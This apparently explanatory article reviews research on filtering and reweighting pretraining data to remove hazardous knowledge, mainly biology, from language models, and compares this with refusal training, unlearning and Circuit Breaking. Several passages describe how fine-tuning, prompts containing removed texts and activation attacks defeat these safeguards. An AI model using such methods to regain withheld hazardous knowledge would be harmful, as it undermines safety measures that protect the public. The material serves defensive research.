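# Leaving Out and Repeating Training Data to Shape Language Models

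## What a language model learns from its data, and two ways to change it

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts a very large collection of documents, called the corpus, as accurately as possible. The corpus supplies most of what the model starts out with, including facts, languages, styles of argument, and ways of answering a question. Developers can therefore change a model by changing its corpus. They can remove chosen material before training, which is called exclusion or filtering, or make chosen material a larger share of the training text, which is called emphasis.

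Leaving out data and repeating it are both ordinary parts of building a model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) report that most leading developers do at least basic filtering as part of their safety work. The extent of the filtering varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from pretraining text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

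### From predicted tokens to knowledge and habits

Training software cuts the corpus into tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

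loss = −ln p(actual next token, given all the tokens before it)

Suppose a document contains "the capital of Peru is Lima". A model's loss at the position of "Lima" is 1.61 if it gives that word a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if it gives it 0.9. The software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it, and moves on to more text.

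Training favours parameters that encode the fact about Peru because they predict such sentences better. The same parameters also contribute to many other predictions. The model learns habits in the same way. If angry forum posts in the corpus mostly draw angry replies, the model learns to predict an angry reply to an angry post. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true, so a model can learn a common falsehood just as it learns a fact.

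A language model can learn a lot from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. Anyone who wants to remove a subject from a corpus has to account for such fragments.

Language models are trained in stages of very different sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data for every stage. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled web sources and academic papers. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many, chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens trained the models to handle long documents. Post-training then turned the models into assistants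 through fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. For the larger model, the earlier stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

Pretraining gives a model a great deal of knowledge but no settled role. Given a question, the model may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training teaches it to answer. *OctoThinker* (2025) observes that "midtraining" has no agreed definition and traces the term to a 2024 OpenAI job description. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a workable definition, an intermediate phase whose data is more specialised than pretraining data but still includes some general text.

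Researchers differ on how much post-training contributes. Rathi and Radford hold that pretraining gives a model capabilities indiscriminately and that post-training only draws them out. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Both can be true if post-training mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows. But the more new ability later stages add, the less a developer can control a model's abilities by curating its pretraining data.

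### Exclusion: how a filter sorts a corpus

A developer who excludes material starts by naming a forget domain, the knowledge to remove, and a retain domain, the knowledge to keep. A modern corpus holds at least hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to sort them. The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filters out texts related to biological threats, shows the usual order of steps.

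For the first stage of filtering, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents in the forget domain, then searched every document in the corpus for those terms. They kept documents with fewer than two matches without further review, so a simple text search was enough to clear about 92% of the pretraining documents.

The rest went to a classifier, a much smaller language model. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled documents to tell threat-related biology from general biology and everyday text. The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the document belongs to the forget domain. The developer sets a threshold, and the pipeline removes every document that scores above it. The researchers estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the main model, because it handled only the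 documents with listed terms.

The threshold is where judgement enters. Imagine a developer who wants to exclude instructions for picking locks, and nine documents that a word list has flagged:

| Document | In the forget domain? | Score | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrated lock-picking guide | yes | 0.97 | removed | removed | removed |
| Forum thread on picking tools | yes | 0.88 | removed | removed | removed |
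| Notes from a locksmith course | yes | 0.74 | kept | removed | removed |
| Review of bicycle locks | no | 0.66 | kept | removed | removed |
| Crime novel with an accurate picking scene | yes | 0.52 | kept | removed | removed |
| History of the door lock | no | 0.45 | kept | kept | removed |
| Patent for a hotel key card | no | 0.31 | kept | kept | removed |
| Travel blog that explains how to open a jammed suitcase | yes | 0.18 | kept | kept | removed |
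| Timetable for a canal lock | no | 0.04 | kept | kept | kept |
| **Precision** | | | 2 of 2 (100%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| **Recall** | | | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

Precision is the share of removed documents that should have been removed. Recall is the share of targeted documents that the filter caught. A threshold of 0.80 removes nothing useful but leaves most of the lock-picking material in place. A threshold of 0.10 removes all of that material, but also a product review, a history and a patent. No threshold in the table achieves both perfect precision and perfect recall, because the suitcase blog scores lower than three harmless documents.

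These figures also overstate how well the filter works, because they leave out the targeted documents that the word list missed. If the list flags 90% of the targeted documents in a corpus and the classifier catches 80% of those, the whole pipeline has a recall of 72%. Changing the classifier's threshold cannot raise that above 90%.

Which error matters more depends on the purpose. O'Brien and colleagues worried about misses, so they deliberately removed too much. One of their two filters skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Rathi and Radford found that with a low threshold, even a poor classifier can filter effectively if the model is large enough, though performance outside the forget domain also suffered. They also filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps the harmless parts of a mixed document.

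A classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it will filter training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested several classifiers on artificial documents about weapons of mass destruction and ordinary science. The best had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96, and a smaller one scored 0.94. The researchers then trained models on the filtered text. With the smaller classifier alone, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss. When the team added the higher-scoring classifier as a second check, accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge test rose slightly. They suspect that real web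 pages differ too much from the artificial documents used to test the classifiers.

Bengio and colleagues attribute other errors to the many languages on the web and to texts whose harmfulness depends on context. They also judge that filtering works better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

A developer who removes training data must decide what to replace it with. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained on their filtered corpus for slightly more than one full pass. Either way, the remaining kinds of text make up a larger share of the training data, so a comparison between a filtered and an unfiltered model measures the effect of the replacement as well as the removal.

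### Emphasis: what it adds and what it displaces

A developer can emphasize something in the training data in three ways. The first is to repeat the same documents, so the model trains on identical wording several times. The second is to raise a source's sampling weight, the fraction of all training tokens that come from it. The third is to add new texts that make the same point in other words, often written by another language model. *Safety Pretraining*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses the third method, rewriting unsafe web pages as safer narratives and generating texts that demonstrate refusals.

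Repetition and sampling weight are easy to confuse, because a higher weight may or may not cause repetition. If a source holds plenty of unused text, a higher weight brings in more distinct documents. Once the source runs out, the same documents come round again. The arithmetic is simple:

passes = (sampling weight × training tokens) / source size

In a training run of 1,000 billion tokens, a source with a sampling weight of 1% supplies 10 billion tokens. If the source contains 10 billion tokens, that is one pass through it. A weight of 5% draws 50 billion tokens, or five passes. The run stays the same length, so the extra 40 billion tokens replace 40 billion tokens from other sources.

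If the displacement is spread evenly, all other text shrinks by about 4%, from 990 billion tokens to 950 billion, which may do little harm. If the developer instead takes the whole 40 billion from one source of 80 billion, half of that source is excluded from training, though perhaps nobody described the change as an exclusion. The corpus also becomes less varied. If no other text repeats, the run contains 960 billion distinct tokens instead of 1,000 billion.

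Adding newly written text on the same subject avoids the repetition but still displaces text from other sources. With 40 billion new tokens, the source grows to 50 billion and a 5% weight amounts to one pass, but the run still includes 40 billion fewer tokens from the other sources. A developer can avoid this only by lengthening the run to 1,040 billion tokens and paying for the extra computation.

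Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, ran into this problem while choosing the data mixture for Olmo 3. Methods that search for the best sampling weights often assume unlimited data. Such a method might assign code a weight of 40% when code makes up only 5% of the available text. If the training run has as many tokens as the available text, that means eight passes over the code. The researchers therefore cap the number of passes at k, which limits each source's weight to k × source size / training tokens. With a cap of four, the 10-billion-token source above could have a weight of at most 4%. As they loosened the cap, the weight on software development rose and the weight on literature fell. Whether such a trade helps the model depends on how useful a repeated token is compared with a new one.

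### Refusal training and unlearning

Exclusion and emphasis are alternatives to methods that developers apply after the model has learned, the most common of which is refusal training. During post-training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it is likely to refuse, though it mostly retains the knowledge. EleutherAI's post accompanying *Deep Ignorance*, the paper by O'Brien and colleagues, classes refusal training as suppression and calls such measures fragile because many prompts get around them.

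Unlearning goes further and tries to remove the knowledge from the finished model. One technique, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to increase the loss on forget-domain texts. Another, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on those texts towards a random pattern while holding its activity on retained texts steady. Removing knowledge this way is difficult because a network does not store medicine or virology in a separate place. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

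The weakness matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. The developer of such a model cannot monitor its use or recall the copies. If the model never learned a piece of knowledge, an outsider has to teach it from scratch, and this is the main argument for acting during pretraining.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared the options on small models, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how many tokens of medical papers an outsider would need to bring each model to the medical loss of an unfiltered one. At about one billion parameters, a model trained on filtered data needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding RMU after pretraining raised the figure to 0.15 million, and interleaving pretraining with gradient ascent on some of the removed documents raised it to 2.09 million. This suggests that acting during pretraining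 works better than acting afterwards, but the two treatments also used different techniques, so timing may not explain the difference. Starting the gradient ascent later in pretraining made relearning even harder, while starting it earlier did less damage to other knowledge in the larger models. Even the strongest treatment could be undone with little training, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion these models were trained on.

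Acting early also has drawbacks. A fault in the filter affects all the training that follows, whereas a developer can fix a fault in refusal training by repeating days of post-training. Much of the knowledge a developer might exclude also has legitimate uses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding skill, which is commercially valuable but also helps attackers. And excluding information from the training data doesn't stop a user from supplying it in a prompt.

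An experiment with either method therefore has to answer three questions. The first is what changed, which is measured by comparing loss, test scores or behaviour on the targeted subject between models that differ only in their data. The second is what else changed. Damage is most likely in closely related subjects, such as biology when the target is medicine, and in the subjects of whatever text the developer displaced. The third is whether the change lasted. A filtered model may relearn the missing subject in midtraining, in post-training or when an outsider trains it further, and the tokens and computation this takes measure its tamper resistance. If the developer instead added text to instil a habit, later training may weaken that habit.

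## Leaving out biological-threat texts: the Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a developer can keep a model ignorant of one branch of biology without making it worse at everything else, and whether that ignorance lasts once outsiders can retrain the model. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The control model learned from an unfiltered corpus, and the others learned from versions of the same corpus without the texts that the team's filter had linked to biological threats.

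Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion of web text in pretraining and 50 billion of a richer mixture in midtraining. The models had the same architecture and training settings, so the data should account for any clear difference in what they learned. The team added extra science to the midtraining mixture, 23% of which was academic papers, because they wanted a control that did well on biological threats. If the control knew little about the subject, filtering could make little difference. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

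The researchers built their tests around what they call proxy knowledge rather than weapon instructions. Proxy knowledge consists of published facts about viruses, genetics and laboratory technique that are closely related to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in themselves. This let the researchers publish their models and methods, although they withheld the filtered corpus as a precaution. It also means that the tests measure factual knowledge from the scientific literature, but not the other abilities needed to help somebody carry out an attack.

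### What the filter removed

The filter's first stage was a list of 6,178 terms. On a set of labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of those in the forget domain, but only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged there. The test could not show how many relevant pages the list misses on the open web, because the web pages in the test set were ones the list had already flagged. The team did not measure precision or recall on the training corpus, which would have required labelling many documents.

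The paper's two main filters, called strong and weak, were identical in pretraining. Both used only the word list and removed 8.42% of documents. In midtraining, the strong filter removed every document the list flagged, 9.36% of the total. The weak filter passed the flagged documents to the classifier and removed only 4.96%. The team replaced the removed documents with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science in the mixture roughly constant.

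Even the weak filter was strict, with a threshold of 0.0105. It removed a document if the classifier gave any passage in it more than a 1.05% chance of belonging to the forget domain. With a threshold of 0.5 at both stages, the same two-step filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents.

The filters removed mostly scientific papers and web pages from the midtraining mixture. Some had nothing to do with biology. A sample of documents removed by the weak filter includes a news report on oil prices and an encyclopaedia entry on a cancelled college basketball tournament, both mentioning Covid-19. The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably have a high rate of such errors.

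### What the filtered models had learned

The team tested knowledge of the forget domain with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the public benchmark Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The team found that a model could score well above that without reading the questions. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models got more than half of the answers right when they saw only the options.

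O'Brien and colleagues therefore scored their models in two stricter ways. First, they discarded the 405 questions that all three of those models had answered without reading them, which left 868. Second, they built a version that hides the options, using 1,076 questions that make sense without them. The software separately measures how probable the model finds each of the four answers, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable as the model's choice. Because the model cannot compare the options, it cannot pick one for looking different from the rest.

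| Test | Chance | Unfiltered control | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget domain, multiple choice | 25% | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Forget domain, options hidden | 25% | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | near 0% | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
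| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 25% | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

With the options hidden, the strong filter removed all of the control's margin over chance and the weak filter removed 84% of it. In the multiple-choice format, the strong filter removed only 42% of the margin and the weak filter half. The team concludes that filtering brings the models close to chance, which is true of the hidden-option test but overstates the multiple-choice result.

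Some of the filtered models' remaining score on the multiple-choice test probably reflects skill at taking tests. On the 405 discarded questions, which a model can answer from the options alone, the weakly filtered model scored 57%. The other 868 questions may contain milder clues of the same kind. The team also tested whether the filtered models did badly because they had seen fewer exam questions. They trained the control and the weakly filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice exercises, from which they had removed anything the word list flagged. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points.

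Filtering only slightly reduced performance elsewhere. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The researchers claim no overall loss only for subjects outside biology, which is appropriate because filtering removed so many biology papers. Differences of a point or two are weak evidence of an effect, since the weakly filtered model beat the control by seven points on LAMBADA, a test of completing stories, and removing virology papers is unlikely to have caused that improvement. The replacement text or ordinary variation between training runs is a more likely cause.

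As an alternative to filtering, the team applied Circuit Breaking, a post-training defence, to the unfiltered model. It adds a small set of parameters trained to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text, but to turn it in a direction unrelated to the original on forget-domain text, so that later layers cannot use it. A second version also disturbs the internal activity during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge, then trains the model to suppress it.

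Neither approach had a clear lead on ordinary questions. Circuit Breaking did slightly better in the multiple-choice format, and filtering did slightly better when the answer options were hidden. When prompts were designed to draw out the knowledge, filtering better resisted an automatically optimised prompt, while Circuit Breaking better resisted one that supplied worked examples. A company that gives users access to its model only through its own interface could reasonably choose either approach.

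### Retraining the filtered models

The results were very different for open-weight models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the forget-domain papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two processors. This was a demanding test because the WMDP-Bio questions came from the same body of papers. The longest attack in the earlier studies of comparable defences that the team surveyed ran for 3,000 steps.

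The filtered models recovered part of the missing knowledge but scored below the unfiltered control at the end. The models with Circuit Breaking alone returned to the control's level after a little of this training. O'Brien and colleagues put the advantage of filtering at more than tenfold. Circuit Breaking failed even when they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, whereas the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that adapted a model protected by Circuit Breaking to its own documents could therefore remove the defence by accident.

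This is likely because Circuit Breaking leaves the knowledge in the model's parameters and blocks access to it. Further training on almost any text can restore that access, whereas a filtered model still has to learn the facts.

The one exception was an attack that directly altered the models' internal activity. Under this attack, the filtered models gave a surprising number of correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden, so the researchers suspect that the attack improved the models' guessing. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

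The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the models had trained on, and the team admits that 10,000 steps is not very much. An attacker with the equipment and expertise to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. In EleutherAI's account, O'Brien and colleagues say they expect filtering to provide resistance, but not to withstand unlimited training on good data. They hope good data will be scarce, since the WMDP datasets and tests alone cost more than $200,000 to make. They left open how well an attacker would do with a cheaper, rougher collection.

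Another result gives some reason to doubt the figure. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered medical models needed only 0.10 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model, about three thousand times fewer. The two studies used different models and subjects, but the difference in what they measured may matter more. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical papers, which can fall quickly as a model picks up the vocabulary and style of a field. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts, which a model must encounter before it can learn them. A filter can therefore look easier to undo when measured by loss than by WMDP-Bio.

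The size of the models is another reason for caution. The team stopped once the control model could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. On the stricter multiple-choice questions, the control scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model of similar size, scored 65%. These experiments don't show how well a filter would work in a model that learns more from each document.

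The team also tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by adding false text, reasoning that false beliefs should slow relearning more than ignorance alone. They had another language model rewrite the forget-domain papers with incorrect biology, then mixed the results into midtraining. One version contained subtle errors that a layperson would miss, while the other replaced each paper's substance with garbled school-level cell biology.

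Training on the false papers did not work. Fine-tuning attacks became slightly less effective on the multiple-choice test, but on the other tests the papers made no difference or raised the scores. The researchers suggest that the papers familiarized the models with the language of the field, which was enough to exploit weaknesses in the test. They also suspect that the errors, invented separately for each document, were not consistent enough for a model to learn a coherent false account.

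### When the missing text is in the prompt

Filtering removes facts from a model's training data, but the model can still read those facts in a prompt. To measure how much that matters, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a different forget-domain paper. The questions were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. The researchers tested every model twice, once with only the question and once with the abstract in the prompt as well.

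The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered control with them. They may have scored slightly lower than the control because background knowledge helps a reader make sense of an abstract. Real searches should help a model less than this test did, because they can miss the right page or return misleading ones. Still, filtering the 550 billion tokens of training data did almost nothing to stop the models from using abstracts they were given.

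Circuit Breaking fills this gap because it acts on the model's internal activity, whether the information comes from training or from the prompt. Filtered models with Circuit Breaking failed to answer correctly even when the answer was in the prompt. They also resisted prompts with worked examples better than models that relied on filtering alone. The combination protected against a wider range of attacks than any other defence in the study.

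Every defence, including filtering combined with Circuit Breaking, failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on forget-domain papers and then supplied the abstracts. This is expected from the separate results, because fine-tuning removes Circuit Breaking and leaves a filtered model that can still use the abstracts it is given. This is the most important result for open-weight models, since anyone able to download and retrain a model can use both methods.

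A developer who keeps the parameters private can benefit from the same gap. The paper suggests training a filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Other users would get the filtered model without the database.

### Anthropic's filter and OpenAI's halved biology data

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025, that covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. They compared six ways to find the relevant documents. The method that needed the least computation counted names from a list of hazardous items. Another was a simple classifier that looked at single words and pairs of words. A third trained a language model on harmful texts and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than an ordinary one did. The remaining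 methods used language models to classify documents, either a small one trained on labelled examples or Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the tests but would have cost too much to run over a whole corpus. The team chose the small classifier alone, because neither a second check by Claude nor the list of names reliably improved it.

That filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance on WMDP questions, while the weak filter in Deep Ignorance removed roughly half. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's control model scored less than nine points above chance and the company describes the model only as medium-sized. Both studies found little damage elsewhere. Chen and colleagues saw the greatest risk in ordinary chemistry and biology, where performance fell first when they lowered the threshold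 too far. Their mathematics results were too noisy to interpret. They did not test whether fine-tuning or a prompt containing the relevant information would restore the knowledge.

O'Brien welcomed the agreement between the two studies but found it hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He most likely meant a comparison involving gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI released that August. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets to about half their usual share. They wanted to know whether this had made the model weaker in biology.

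They compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which scores about the same on general science and mathematics but was trained without halving the biology data. They first trained both models not to refuse, so that refusals would not distort the scores. gpt-oss then did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had made no substantial difference. They found this somewhat reassuring, because an attacker might not gain much by training the model on the missing data.

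This is evidence against removing some of the documents on a subject, whereas O'Brien's team tried to remove all of them in Deep Ignorance. A fact that appears in forty documents still appears in about twenty after the cut, which may be enough for a model to learn it. The two OpenAI models were also separate products and may have differed in many ways besides their biology data, while O'Brien and Chen each trained pairs of models for the comparison. Together, the three studies suggest that removing some of the documents on a subject achieves much less than removing all of them, though nobody has tested the two side by side on the same large model.

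Wallace and colleagues also give an idea of what a well-funded attacker could do with a filtered open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had millions of dollars to spend on computation, and trained gpt-oss to answer hazardous questions using a web browser. This is much like the combined attack that defeated every defence in Deep Ignorance. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained model did about as well on average as o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high biological risk. OpenAI judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what other open-weight models already offered, and released it.

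AI companies probably have better evidence internally. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies have the resources for such experiments but avoid revealing how they pretrain their models. She blamed competition and the fear of copyright claims.

### Could a model work out what it never read?

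When the paper came out, some readers objected that even if a filter worked perfectly, a capable model might still rebuild the missing knowledge from the science that remains. Suppose a model was trained on nothing about picking locks but a great deal about springs, pins and friction. A user who asks it about "lock-picking" may get no useful answer, but may then succeed by describing the mechanism and asking how to make it turn. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove mechanics from the training data as well, or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would make the model worse for honest users. One reader argued conversely that a model that is so easy to keep ignorant cannot be very clever.

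O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a few documents. Much of experimental biology is like that. The result of a particular experiment on a particular organism is hard to deduce from general principles, and someone who has not read the result may have to repeat the experiment. The weakly filtered model fits this account, since its overall MMLU score barely changed while its score on the specialised facts fell nearly to chance.

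But these were small models with no training in extended reasoning, and the tests measured recall of facts rather than the ability to derive something the model had not read. The objectors granted that the models of 2025 were poor at such derivation, but they worried about later ones. In reply, the authors' side conceded that filtering is far from perfect and may not scale, but argued that it could still be a useful layer of protection for open-weight models, whose other safeguards are easy to remove. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another research group, wanted to measure how the effect changes with model size but lacked the computing power.

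### O'Brien's reassessment

By autumn 2026 O'Brien believed that the paper had been too optimistic, though he withdrew none of its results. Its aim had been to show what filtering can do, but he thought it should have been to warn developers of open-weight models that filtering is not enough. An attacker can still fine-tune the model on the missing subject or put the texts in the prompt. The paper reports both weaknesses, the second in its abstract, but he now thinks they matter far more than he did when he wrote it.

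The change of mind concerns an argument the team made in a 2025 footnote. They said that a model with a search tool gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool without the model. That made sense for a chatbot that finds a page and summarises it, and O'Brien now says he was judging by the chatbots of the time. He can program, yet he gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an agent that can read a paper and then plan and carry out the work could greatly help somebody who already has the paper.

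This weakens the case for filtering alone more than any of the test scores do. If the danger lies in what a model can do with a text, keeping the text out of its training protects only against people who cannot find it elsewhere. O'Brien worries that companies nonetheless treat filtering as a robust solution, and he raised Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro as a possible example. Another researcher doubted that many open-weight developers say much about filtering at all. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then to stop working as models improve. He thinks open-weight developers need a way to stop a model from learning a dangerous subject later or reasoning about it from a prompt, and that this will take new science rather than larger filters.

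## Leaving out medicine token by token

The filters in Deep Ignorance and the one that Chen and colleagues built at Anthropic kept or removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens and left the rest of each document in place. They targeted medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show a measurable dangerous ability.

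The forget domain was knowledge that a clinician would use, such as symptoms, diagnoses, drugs, human physiology and virology. Psychology, public health, childcare and biology stayed in the corpus. Biology was the subject most at risk of accidental damage, so it was the main test of the filter's side effects. The corpus was FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. When trained on a more ordinary web corpus, even the largest models in the study had done badly on medical tests, so a filter would have had little medical knowledge to remove.

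### Why a document is a coarse unit

Medical text turns up all over the web. By the researchers' count, only about 23% of the documents in the corpus contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. The remaining 40% contained a little medical text, as a travel guide with a line about malaria tablets would. A document filter must either keep such pages and let medical text through, or remove them and discard a lot of non-medical text.

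Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical. Only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so the filter removed about as much non-medical text as medical text. It also missed the medical passages in the other documents.

They compared two ways of filtering tokens instead. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens, but the training software ignores its errors on them. With removal, the software also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Marta missed the ferry because her insulin pump had failed", and the classifier marks "insulin" and "pump" as medical. Treating each word as one token, the options are:

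| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | Marta missed the ferry because her insulin pump had failed | every word |
| Loss masking | Marta missed the ferry because her insulin pump had failed | every word except "insulin" and "pump" |
| Removal | Marta missed the ferry because her ■ ■ had failed | every word except the two placeholders |
| Document filtering | the whole page or nothing | every word on the page or nothing |

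Both token methods set the loss to zero at medical tokens and leave it unchanged everywhere else. In the example, a model trained with loss masking is never trained to predict "insulin". It still reads the word before predicting "had failed", so it can learn that an insulin pump is something that breaks. Removal prevents this, but it leaves a gap in the sentence, so the model has less context for predicting the words that follow.

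### Finding the medical tokens

To train a token classifier, Rathi and Radford needed examples of medical tokens. Labelled tokens, unlike labelled documents, are hard to find or make, so the researchers obtained theirs from the internal activity of another language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's activity at each token as a combination of features. It is called sparse because it uses only a few of its thousands of features for any one token. Many features respond to a recognisable subject. In Gemma, one responds to references to health and another to research on a particular drug.

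Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each of about 16,000 features, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. The researchers discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at least four standard deviations above their average. They required two because the more general features also respond to ordinary biochemistry. A token next to a medical one then counted too if any medical feature responded to it at all, and the software repeated this step until the labels stopped changing. The labels could therefore cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of "catheter" alone.

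Running a nine-billion-parameter model over the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. It needed context from both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer and the deciding word may come later. They therefore combined two small language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards. A simple linear formula turns the models' joint activity at each token into a probability that the token is medical. They fitted the formula on 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical.

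The final version, with 224 million parameters, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.894 on web pages it had not seen in training. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812 on the same pages. The document classifier scored 0.941 on its own task but made the worse filter. F1 measures agreement with the labels, and even when a document is labeled correctly, half of the text removed with it can be harmless.

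### Exams and health questions

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They first compared token and document filtering at 521 million parameters, with thresholds that removed 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical papers, token filtering left a lower loss on biology papers, so it removed as much medical knowledge with less damage to knowledge of biology.

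The researchers gave medical exams only to the 1.8-billion-parameter models, because smaller ones did too badly even without filtering. They first trained each model on 122,000 general multiple-choice questions to teach it the format. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and from the United States medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on other sciences or on the humanities. It lowered scores on the American exam and on medical questions from MMLU more than document filtering did, while models filtered by either method did equally well on everything the researchers wanted to keep.

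A model's score on a multiple-choice exam stops falling at chance, so the exam cannot measure any further loss of knowledge. The researchers therefore trained the same models to chat and asked them common health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was fluent, relevant and factually correct.

Token filtering made the answers much worse, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. The main text gives a tenfold drop in correctness, while a figure caption gives a drop of up to twentyfold. For fluency and relevance, the main text gives a fourfold drop and the caption a threefold one. No table of the underlying rates resolves these differences. Both correctness figures could be right if the larger one applies to only one of the two token methods, so "about tenfold or more" is the safest reading.

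The sample answers show the damage more clearly. When the researchers asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food and a bacterial toxin. The document-filtered model also named food but got some details wrong. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked about the difference between a cold and Covid, all three filtered models talked about low temperatures. Yet they wrote ordinary English and followed general instructions nearly as well as the unfiltered model, though the comparison on instructions rests on a single training run.

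### What "compute slowdown" measures

The paper's best-known result is that token removal slowed medical learning by a factor of about 7,000, against about 30 for document filtering. Both figures are for the largest models. Neither refers to the time a model takes to answer, or to the cost of restoring the knowledge. They compare two amounts of training computation that lead to the same loss on medical text:

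compute slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

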